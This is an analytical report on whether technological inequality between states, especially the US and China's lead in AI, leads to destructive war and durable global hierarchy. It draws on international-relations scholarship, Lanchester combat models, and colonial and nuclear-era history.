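# Technological inequality between states: how it can lead to destructive war and a lasting global hierarchy

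## The argument and its main terms

Technological inequality between states means that some countries have militarily useful technology that others lack or use much less well. Ocean-going warships, the atomic bomb and precision-guided weapons each began in one or a few countries, some of which used them against people who had nothing comparable. The newest case is artificial intelligence (AI), in which the United States and China lead. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much power a large lead in AI would give either country over other states.

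The worry about technological inequality between states is that the leading states, the few at the frontier of military technology, will use their advantage destructively and then keep it permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is a recent version of this argument. No authority currently stands above states, a condition scholars call anarchy. Rendall et al. argue that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could replace anarchy with hierarchy. They also argue that a race towards superintelligence could cause a war well before anyone won the race, because each side would fear that the balance of power was about to shift. The third danger they describe, that people lose control of the AI, does not depend on inequality between states.

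### Three premises and a conclusion

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Concentration: advanced technology can concentrate military strength in a few leading states.
2. Destructive use: a large lead makes those states more likely to use force destructively.
3. Durable hierarchy: the leading states can keep the others behind.

If all three hold, technological inequality between states can lead to destructive war and to a lasting global hierarchy.

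The two halves of that conclusion rest on different premises. War follows from concentration and destructive use, while lasting hierarchy follows from concentration and the power to keep others behind. So a reader can accept one half and reject the other. A leading state might fight ruinous wars and still lose its lead within ten years, or stay ahead for a century and rarely fight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step in a causal chain leading to an AI catastrophe needs its own evidence, since support for one step is not support for the whole. The same applies here. A successful missile test, for example, does not show whether the owner will use the missile in war.

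The first premise is concentration. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists military domination of rivals among the possible uses of AI. The premise would be much weaker if rivals could easily copy each advance, or if older weapons could offset newer ones. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived. History also gives some reason for doubt. In *Back to Bipolarity* (2024), the political scientist Jennifer Lind looked at the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and found that many competed with the leading state on only a quarter or a third of its economic output. The Soviet Union kept up its rivalry with the United States for decades, though its output never exceeded about 44 percent of American output. This evidence is indirect, because output is a rough proxy for military technology, but it shows that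 a state can be well behind and still be dangerous.

The evidence would count against destructive use if states with large leads fought no more often, and no more destructively, than states close to parity in similar disputes. People usually cite the American record. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro counted the United States as at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the end of the Cold War, which he dates to 1989. By his figures, the country's first two decades without a military equal make up less than 10 percent of its history but more than 25 percent of its time at war. William Wohlforth, whom Monteiro quotes, had argued in 1999 that American superiority favours peace, because no other major power can hope to win a contest for leadership and none wants to attract Washington's hostility.

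They could both be partly right. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one of them; the wars he describes are between that power and much weaker states, or among the weaker states. But his figures count years, not deaths, they come from a single country, and he considers the period too short for a systematic test. The figures therefore do little more than make the premise plausible.

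The boldest claim is that the hierarchy would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that countries at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by shaping international regulation in their own favour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that a lead in AI, past a certain point, can last indefinitely or even grow. There is plenty of evidence against this premise, because past leads have ended even though the leader wanted to keep them. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States first used one, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), judges that it would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies. By Lind's measures, China became a superpower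 during two decades in which the United States was the strongest state in the world. Anyone who believes a lead in AI could be permanent therefore has to explain why AI would differ from these cases.

### Leads, gaps and deterrence

*Power inequality* is a large gap between states in what each can do to the other by force or threat. In the age of colonial conquest, European states could land soldiers in Australia, but the people who lived there could not land any in Europe. *Technological lead* is a narrower term. It means that one side has a militarily useful technology that its rivals lack or use much less well. The United States had such a lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only state with the atomic bomb.

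A lead in one technology does not necessarily give a state overall superiority. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, which was about as large a lead in a single technology as any state has ever had. Monteiro does not count those four years as a period of American supremacy, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass, and on his account these balanced the bomb.

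*Unipolarity* is a world with one great power that no other state can match militarily. The standard example is the United States after the Soviet collapse, when it accounted for close to half of the world's military spending and had a navy superior to all the others combined. Lind argues that this period has ended. By the thresholds she derives from past great powers, China qualifies easily, Russia and India spend too little on their armed forces, and Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the necessary militaries. *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), which she wrote for a wider audience, restates her conclusion that America and China are the only great powers. If she is right, each leading state now has one serious rival and many much weaker neighbours, and the argument may hold for the neighbours even if it fails for the rival.

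*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening harm that the attacker will not accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but will not risk a major American city to do so. The threat works only if the defender can still carry it out after being hit. *Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Missile submarines are the classic means, because an attacker cannot count on finding them in time.

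### Rank and authority

Rank is a state's strength relative to other states. A high-ranking state can still have little authority, meaning that other states seldom obey it. In 2003, for example, Canada refused to join the American invasion of Iraq even though the United States was far stronger.

*Hierarchy* here means a lasting ranking in which some states can direct or limit what others do. One example is the order in East Asia from 1368 to 1841, in which China's neighbours accepted Chinese authority. *Embedded authority* (2017) also distinguishes hierarchy from mere inequality, because hierarchy requires a dominant actor with some control over a subordinate one. Monteiro uses this distinction to separate unipolarity from hegemony. After the Cold War the United States ranked first by a wide margin, but other states kept much of their freedom of action, so the system remained anarchic. If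 the United States had been able to control the external behaviour of every other state, he would call it a hegemon and the system hierarchical.

Scholars disagree about how much consent the word "hierarchy" implies. Zarakol, in *Theorising Hierarchies*, describes a narrow usage, in which hierarchy is legitimate authority based on a bargain, and a broad one, in which it is a deep structure of organised inequality that nobody designed and that is hard to renegotiate. In the narrow sense, being subordinate can be a fair deal. Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, compared many countries and found that those in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence. He reads this as a trade of some sovereignty for protection. That reading is reasonable, but we would also expect low military spending if a dominant state kept its subordinates from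 arming, so the spending figures alone cannot show whether subordinates agreed to the arrangement or had it imposed on them.

To support the premise about durable hierarchy, someone therefore has to show that weaker states do things they would otherwise refuse to do, or give up things they would otherwise do, and that this continues for a long time. Evidence that the leading states stay richer and better armed shows only that they rank higher.

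### Destructive empowerment

This report uses "destructive empowerment" as a working label for the link between a technological lead and destructive war. The term, which is not an established one, means a gain in capability that leaves its holder both more able to destroy and less restrained from doing so.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, used similar words for nearly the opposite fear, a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He pointed out that nuclear weapons had, at least for a time, required rare materials and closely guarded information. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone could enable a small group to cause mass destruction. Joy also quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist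 known as the Unabomber, about a "tiny elite" in command of the machines, but it describes that elite ruling the mass of humanity, not some states ruling others.

Joy feared technology that spreads widely, whereas the argument about leading states concerns technology that only a few states have. Bostrom has a thought experiment for each danger. In "easy nukes", anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few people are bound to use one. In "safe first strike", only powerful states have the weapons, but whichever strikes first escapes serious harm. The difference matters because a remedy for one danger can worsen the other. Bostrom suggests that a world of easy nukes would call for pervasive surveillance and much stronger global governance, and he presents his hypothesis as a consideration to weigh when judging moves towards a unipolar world. Someone who fears the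 leading states will see such measures as giving more power to those most likely to misuse it.

Destructive empowerment has two parts, ability and restraint, and one can change without the other. Suppose two states each have 200 nuclear missiles and equally good crews. The first faces an enemy whose submarines would survive any attack and destroy several of the state's cities in reply. The second faces an enemy with no weapons that would survive, so only the second can fire without losing cities of its own. If its enemy acquired a few such submarines, the second state would be restrained too, even though it still had all 200 missiles. A purely defensive invention, such as a working missile shield, can therefore weaken restraint without adding to the arsenal.

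Something like this happened in the Cold War. As Bostrom recounts, American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive nuclear strike before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired reasonably secure second-strike forces. Many nuclear strategists credit those forces with the stability that followed. The arsenals meanwhile kept growing, to a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Ability and restraint rose together, and a tally of warheads would have missed the change that mattered. (Some scholars put the survival of the period down to luck, so the strategists' explanation is not the only one.)

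Bostrom's safe first strike also exposes a gap in the argument. Neither side is ahead, but either could win by striking first, and each is tempted to do so because it fears that the other will. Restraint can therefore collapse when equals fear each other, as well as when a stronger state can attack with impunity. Only the second is a consequence of inequality, so not every dangerous weapon is evidence for the argument.

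### Canada and North Korea

The United States is vastly stronger than Canada, yet the two have not fought since the War of 1812, when Canada was still British territory. Inequality alone is therefore not enough to cause war. Canada also has no nuclear weapons, which makes it what Monteiro calls a minor power, a state that lacks the means to deter the strongest one. This makes the case harder for the argument, because the threat of retaliation in the thought experiment cannot explain the peace. The explanation must be something else, such as the military alliance, trade, or the lack of any quarrel worth a war. But the premise is about likelihood, so one peaceful pair cannot refute it. A fair test would compare many unequal pairs, including those with serious disputes.

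North Korea is also far weaker than the United States by almost any overall measure, and the two do have a serious dispute. Yet Monteiro puts it in the same class as China, Russia and the other nuclear powers, because it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He recognizes that this grouping looks odd, but his test is whether a state can deter attack, and North Korea can do that without approaching parity. If the United States will not accept the loss of one large city to defeat China, it is hard to see why it would accept that loss to defeat North Korea.

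Overall inequality is therefore a poor guide to how freely the stronger state can attack. That freedom depends on whether the weaker state could still do unacceptable harm after being struck, which may depend on whether a few of its weapons survive. For example, a better way of finding North Korea's mobile missile launchers could give the United States more freedom to attack than another aircraft carrier would, even though it would barely change a comparison of the two countries' total strength.

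## How a technological lead becomes military strength

An invention adds nothing to a state's military strength until the state's armed forces can use it, and that can take decades. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and by 1900 the British fleet had wireless telegraphs. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully. According to Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021), senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship because it let people on land give orders to captains at sea.

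Before an invention can strengthen a fighting force, someone has to pay for the equipment, factories have to make enough of it, and soldiers have to learn to use and repair it. Commanders also have to reorganise their units around it and develop a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it. Failure at one step can waste the effort put into the others. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg had only twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Its soldiers also lacked the training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could follow Russian marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 prisoners in the battle.

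### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz reduces these obstacles to two in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends mainly on how much money it takes to adopt, which he calls financial intensity, and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls an organisation's ability to change organisational capital.

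A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* summarises his cases. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The cost has fallen as knowledge has spread, and a state can pay it over many years. Even a crude bomb is worth having, which helps to explain how a country as poor as North Korea built one. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise, and few countries have mastered them. Most others have instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a great deal of organisational change. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

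On this theory, expensive innovations favour rich states, but innovations that require reorganisation can favour newcomers, because the leading state often has the most invested in the old way of fighting. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany was weaker at first but narrowed the gap, partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

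Organisational capital is hard to measure, however. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a sign of its inflexibility, while Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF that size would be a better measure. Without an agreed measure, it is too easy to blame any failed adoption on a rigid organisation after the fact.

### Copying a rival's weapons

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become too complex for a latecomer to catch up easily by copying designs. Many scholars have assumed that copying makes catching up easier than leading, because the latecomer avoids paying for the research. But China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters than Imperial Germany had building a battleship comparable to the *Dreadnought*, even though China has reportedly stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on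 American fighters, radars, missiles and engines.

Copying another state's weapons is hard partly because engineers do not write everything down. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), an article for the Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli give the example of a material code-named Fogbank, used in the warheads of American Trident missiles. When the US Navy began to refurbish the warheads in the 1990s, nobody could make Fogbank any more because the people who had made it in the 1980s had retired or moved on. The Navy spent $69 million and more than ten years relearning how to make its own material.

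Small errors also matter more in modern weapons. An imperfection of a tenth of a millimetre can make a jet engine stall. Even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, as Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). The last stage of development is usually the hardest. Engineers on the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. Stolen data helps most at this stage, when a country has only one or two problems left to solve.

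This account of Chinese engineering dates from 2019. Girishankar and colleagues (January 2026) wrote that China had advanced in AI, robotics and quantum computing during the previous year but still could not produce a certified jet engine. Certification is a standard for civil aircraft, though, so China's fighter engines may be better than this suggests. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. A state that cannot build a fighter can often buy one. But it then needs the seller's spare parts and missiles, so buying narrows its gap with other states more than its gap with the seller.

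### Technologies with many uses

Ding and Dafoe think the largest military changes come from general-purpose technologies rather than narrow ones such as stealth fighters. General-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, keep improving and have uses almost everywhere. Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, radio, centrally controlled guns and eventually radar. It also made the factories that supplied them more productive. But the benefits came slowly. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, and American manufacturing did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after firms had redesigned their factories around electric motors. Radar was not used in war until the Second World War.

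Ding and Dafoe argue that this slow process favours states with a strong civilian industry in the technology. An army can buy a dynamo, but it also needs thousands of electricians, most of whom learn their trade in civilian life. The Russian military tried to do without such an industry. It trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. Yet Russia had no leading electrical companies, and its industry could not replace imports when the First World War cut them off.

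Ding and Dafoe use submarines to answer the objection that Russia was simply poorer than Britain and worse at adopting anything new. Submarines required a much narrower set of skills, and Russia came close to the British standard, with eighteen boats before the war, the best of them equal to foreign designs. This is a clever check, but it rests on one pair of countries, and the Russian submarines depended on German engines.

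Under this theory, countries with many AI engineers and a large AI industry should gain the most from AI. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI might instead spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gap between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a technology is different from using it throughout an army.

They also estimated that the largest military effects of AI might not arrive until around the 2050s, if AI followed the timetable of electricity. The effects may well come sooner, because AI, unlike electricity, can do some of the work of adaptation, for example by writing the software that connects it to older equipment. American forces were already using a commercial AI model in operations in Iran in 2026. That early use does not refute the estimate, since armies had electric searchlights in 1870, before electricity had its largest military effects.

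### Skill and technology in battle

Even a well-equipped army has to fight well. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that advanced weapons do most of their damage when the enemy makes mistakes. His main case is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Most people expected the coalition to win, but its losses were surprisingly low. It lost troops and vehicles at less than a tenth of the rate Israel had in its 1967 victory, which some forecasters had used as their model.

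Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, attributes the low losses to the combination of American technology and Iraqi errors. In the battle of Wadi al Batin, at least 76 stationary Iraqi tanks fired at fully exposed American tanks at point-blank range. They scored between four and eleven hits but destroyed four M1A1 tanks, whose armour is much thinner at the sides and rear. Better gunners would presumably have destroyed many more. Biddle also ran computer simulations of an American attack on a prepared Iraqi position. When he removed the advanced technology but kept the difference in skill, American losses rose about tenfold.

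Daryl Press, one of Biddle's critics, thought that either the skill or the technology would have been enough. At Burqan, American marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle answers that defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, while most American units in that war were attacking prepared positions, which normally causes the attacker heavy losses. The two are to some extent explaining different things, since Press asks why the war was so one-sided and Biddle asks why the winners lost so few soldiers. Biddle's question matters more here, because a government that expects to lose few soldiers has less reason to avoid a war.

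Biddle's later book, *Military Power*, argues more broadly that new technology can, in the words of the Princeton University Press summary, have opposite effects depending on force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. An army that knows how to disperse and use cover can survive modern firepower, while one that does not will suffer more with each improvement in weapons. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, Biddle tested this on a German offensive in 1918, a British one in 1944 and the Gulf War, and with statistics and simulations. If he is right, a technological lead gives the leading states a large advantage over badly trained armies but a much smaller one over a competent rival.

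### Can a small force beat a large one?

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how quality trades off against numbers. Suppose two forces fight, and every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Let A and B be the number of units each side has left. Each unit of the first force destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each unit of the second destroys *b*. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

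dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives the square law:

aA² − bB² = constant

A force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of its units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more units to destroy.

If 100 units face 300, each unit in the smaller force must be 3² = 9 times as effective as an opposing unit for the two sides to be evenly matched. If each is 25 times as effective (*a* = 25, *b* = 1), the constant is 25 × 100² − 300² = 160,000. When the larger force has been destroyed, 25A² = 160,000, so the smaller force wins with A = 80 units left.

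With a tenfold advantage it would also win, but with only about 32 units left. A moderate improvement in technology can therefore turn a victory with heavy losses into one with light losses.

Good tactics can have a similar effect. In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) works out what happens when one side splits its enemy and fights the parts in turn. His analysis implies that if the 100 units in this example had only the ninefold advantage but fought the 300 one group of 100 at a time, they would win with about 82 left, slightly more than if they had fought all 300 at once with the 25-fold advantage.

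The model fits real battles poorly. Its best-known success is Iwo Jima in 1945, where *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) found that the square law explains more than 99 percent of the variation in American troop numbers. But a rival formula, the linear law, explains 90 percent of it, and many other versions of the model do about as well as the square law. The model also assumes a constant rate of killing, but on Iwo Jima the rate varied a lot from day to day and tended to fall. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fits those battles particularly well. *Mass action models of Falklands War battles* (Pincombe and Pincombe, 2016) tested models of this type on six battles, and they explained at most 10 percent of the variation. Chance is part of the reason for the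 poor fit, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025).

This uncertainty makes a large difference to the example. Under the linear law, which Lanchester used for hand-to-hand fighting, strength depends on numbers rather than their square, so the 100 units would need only a threefold advantage to reach parity. MacKay shows that a small, advanced force may fight under conditions close to this early in a battle, because it has plenty of targets while its enemy cannot bring all its units to bear. He also cites an analysis of a range of battles that gives numbers even less weight, so that the smaller force would need an advantage of only about 2.2. The square law helps explain why numbers and quality both matter, but it is not a sound basis for predicting whether a particular state would win a war.

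### What AI adds

AI could increase both quantities in Lanchester's formula. A new fighter pilot needs years of training, and so does the next one. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model to thousands of machines at little cost, and an improvement to one copy can reach all of them quickly. (So can a mistake.)

Copying also lets a military use more machines. If every drone needs its own skilled operator, an air force can fly only as many drones as it has operators. If one person can supervise thirty, the limit becomes the number of drones that factories can build. Under the square law, tripling the number of units is worth as much as making each unit nine times as effective. China makes most of the world's batteries and small drones, so in a war between masses of cheap machines its factories might matter more than an American lead in AI software.

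AI can also speed up decisions. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes two American examples. Project Maven combines intelligence from many sources, and Lattice, a system made by Anduril, shortens the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Faster decisions can make the same missiles more effective, for example by letting a force hit a missile launcher before it moves.

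In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws that would let an attacker disable a radar or a power station. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair those flaws, so the advantage depends heavily on which side searches first.

AI's largest potential effect is on research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. The last century's progress included radar, jet aircraft, spy satellites and the atomic bomb. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Research would therefore accelerate sharply once AI did about as much of it as people do.

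If technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing jet engines and warhead materials takes long physical trial and error, so a state with a large lead in AI might still wait years for better engines.

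### Who holds the inputs in late 2026

The United States and China hold most of the compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent, measured by electrical power. Because the measures differ, the lower figure does not show that China's share has fallen.

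Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world capacity has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in eighteen months, so shares from May 2025 are only a rough guide to late 2026.

Most of this compute belongs to companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The American government therefore depends on firms that may not agree to every military use, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. It also depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. Because those factories are so close to China, America's lead is less secure than its share of compute suggests.

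Frontier model development is just as concentrated. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. In Epoch's data up to August 2026, which Dror Poleg has charted, the two leading countries account for nearly all the compute used to train such models. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to lead in some part of the industry, but Segal thinks they might never catch up if training stays so expensive and AI begins to improve itself.

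Military spending on AI is harder to compare. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal year 2026, mostly for drones and other vehicles, but China publishes no comparable figure. Official budgets also leave out most of the relevant spending. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, whereas the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. If Ding and Dafoe are right about civilian industry, this private spending is a better sign of future military strength than the defence budget.

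Both governments are trying to turn it into military strength. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which sets the goal of "Military AI Dominance". According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy directs the department to become an "AI-first" force, open up its data and expand its compute. It also sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which, according to the department's announcement, include swarms of AI-controlled machines, AI agents for managing battles, faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, and a platform called GenAI.mil that gives staff access to advanced models.

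The U.S. Department of Defense's AI strategy covers organisation as well as equipment. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that each project has a leader who must show progress to senior officials every month, and that the first demonstrations are due in July 2026. The U.S. Navy has since published a plan for an "AI-first" fleet. These plans and deadlines do not show that units can fight with the new systems, just as having good reason to adopt radio in 1899 did not show that the navy could use it well.

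China's main programme is military-civil fusion, which aims to move civilian technologies such as AI quickly into the armed forces. Chinese writers call the wider goal *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentization", by analogy with electrification. Ding and Dafoe note that the Chinese military has long looked for "trump card" weapons that could offset particular American strengths. A state with 11 or 15 percent of the world's compute could offset such strengths without matching the United States overall.

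### How quickly the lead spreads

Cheap weapons already offset some of the advantages of advanced forces, which counts against the concentration premise. In Ukraine, both sides use drones costing a few hundred dollars to destroy armoured vehicles worth millions. Ukraine began the war with hardly any navy, yet its missiles and unmanned boats sank several Russian warships and forced much of the Black Sea Fleet to leave Crimea. In late 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. American and allied warships shot down many of these weapons, often with interceptors that cost far more, but most large shipping companies still sent their vessels around Africa.

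Horowitz describes this response to aircraft carriers, in which states that cannot copy an expensive weapon look for a cheaper way to threaten it. But the Houthis could not stop the United States from bombing Yemen, and Ukraine relied on Western weapons, money and intelligence. Cheap drones have made it harder for strong states to hold territory or keep sea lanes open. They have done much less to protect weak states from air attack, so the leading states keep much of their destructive power.

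AI models themselves spread more easily than warships. In distillation, developers train a weaker model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher". They need only the teacher's answers, so the method can work even when the teacher's inner workings are secret. In 2023 Stanford researchers spent about $600 on a model that followed instructions about as well as a leading commercial one. But they started from a model that Meta had already trained, so a country starting from nothing would have to spend far more.

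Elbaum considers distillation a major reason China has narrowed the gap despite American export controls on chips. On the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in the 2026 Stanford *AI Index*. A popularity ranking is weak evidence about military use, and Elbaum treats access to a frontier model as necessary but not sufficient, because the armed forces still have to test it, connect it to their weapons and train people to use it. He wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does, which would give American forces a head start that public rankings do not measure.

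Some developers give away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

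A three-month lead in AI is tiny by the standards of military history. Armies take years to adopt new equipment, so a slightly older AI model would serve nearly as well for most purposes. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, and a few months is a long time to have the better tool for finding it. The lead would also matter more if AI greatly accelerated research.

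The models are spreading quickly, but the chips and the industry around them remain concentrated. Vietnam, for example, could download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but it would need large numbers of chips to run thousands of copies, and engineers to build them into its weapons. It would also depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. If they stopped, it could use the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka estimated was about six months behind the frontier.

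## Two historical cases: colonial conquest and the American nuclear monopoly

In the nineteenth century, European states used their lead in ships, medicine and guns to conquer most of Africa and much of Asia. The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 was a larger lead, yet after destroying two Japanese cities, the United States never used the bomb in war again. This suggests that a large lead is not enough to make a state destructive, since otherwise we would expect the American monopoly to have led to more deaths than colonial conquest did.

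### Steamships, quinine and guns

Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914, according to a count that the historian Daniel Headrick cites in *Imperialism and Technology*. Most historians had explained this expansion by the conquerors' motives, such as religion, trade and national prestige. Headrick studied how they achieved it and concluded that steam engines, medical advances and better firearms played a major part. He calls technology a necessary explanation for these conquests, but not a sufficient one.

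Steam power let European navies carry guns inland. Sailing warships dominated the open sea, but most sat too deep in the water for rivers and could not easily move against wind and current. In the First Opium War (1839–42), which Britain fought after Chinese officials seized and destroyed its merchants' opium, the British had the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer 184 feet long that carried two heavy guns and needed only about six feet of water. On 7 January 1841 it took part in an attack on the Chinese forts at Chuenpi, downriver from Canton, and one of its rockets blew up a war junk. About 1,500 British and Indian troops faced some 2,000 Chinese. The British had 38 wounded and nobody killed, while roughly 280 Chinese died.

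In the summer of 1842, steamers towed the British sailing fleet up the Yangtze. British troops took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and then threatened Nanjing. China made peace on British terms. It gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

Malaria was the main obstacle in Africa. A British expedition went up the Niger in 1841 with about 150 Europeans and lost more than forty of them, mostly to fever. In 1854 the naval surgeon William Baikie took the steamer *Pleiad* up the same river, gave his crew quinine every day and brought all twelve Europeans back alive.

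Guns improved last. In 1840, a soldier with a musket could fire two or three shots a minute and seldom hit anyone more than a hundred metres away. By the 1890s, a good rifle fired several times as fast and as far, and the Maxim gun, a machine gun invented in 1884, fired about 500 bullets a minute.

The battle of Omdurman, on 2 September 1898, is the best-known example of what such guns could do. Britain, which controlled Egypt, wanted to retake Sudan from the Mahdists, an Islamic movement that had driven the Egyptians out. Herbert Kitchener commanded about 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers, with artillery, Maxim guns and gunboats on the Nile. About 52,000 Mahdists attacked them across open ground in daylight, some with older rifles and most with spears and swords. Around 11,000 Mahdists died and many thousands more were wounded. In Kitchener's army, 48 died and about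 380 were wounded.

Twenty-one of those 48 dead belonged to one cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, which charged a partly hidden Mahdist force with lances and swords. The regiment gave up most of the British advantage by fighting at close quarters, and it lost about one man in twenty, while the rest of the army lost about one in a thousand.

### What the weapons do not explain

In 1883 the Mahdists had destroyed an Egyptian force of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, even though it had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns. Hicks's men were short of water and poorly trained, and they marched into an ambush. Kitchener avoided a similar defeat partly by building a railway across the desert to supply his troops. Most of those troops were Egyptian or Sudanese, and the Egyptian treasury paid most of the cost of the campaign.

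Local soldiers and money mattered even more in India. Headrick attributes the British conquest there to tactics and organisation rather than weapons. At Plassey in 1757 the East India Company had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against a Bengali army of around 50,000. But much of that army stood aside, because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides in return for the throne. Indian bankers supported the plot. A united Bengal could probably have beaten the Company. Instead, the Company soon controlled Bengal's taxes and used them to pay for further wars.

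Disease helped the conquerors in some places and hindered them in others. In the Americas, Spanish settlers brought infections that killed much of the population. In China, disease killed about 450 British soldiers garrisoned on the island of Chusan in the second half of 1840. That was several times the number of British soldiers Chinese forces killed in battle during the entire war.

Geography could cancel a technological lead. In January 1842, seven months before China signed the peace treaty, about 4,500 British and Indian soldiers and 12,000 civilians retreated from Kabul through the mountains. Afghan fighters, cold and hunger killed most of them. Britain had the same industry in both wars, but the steamers it used in China were useless in the Afghan mountains.

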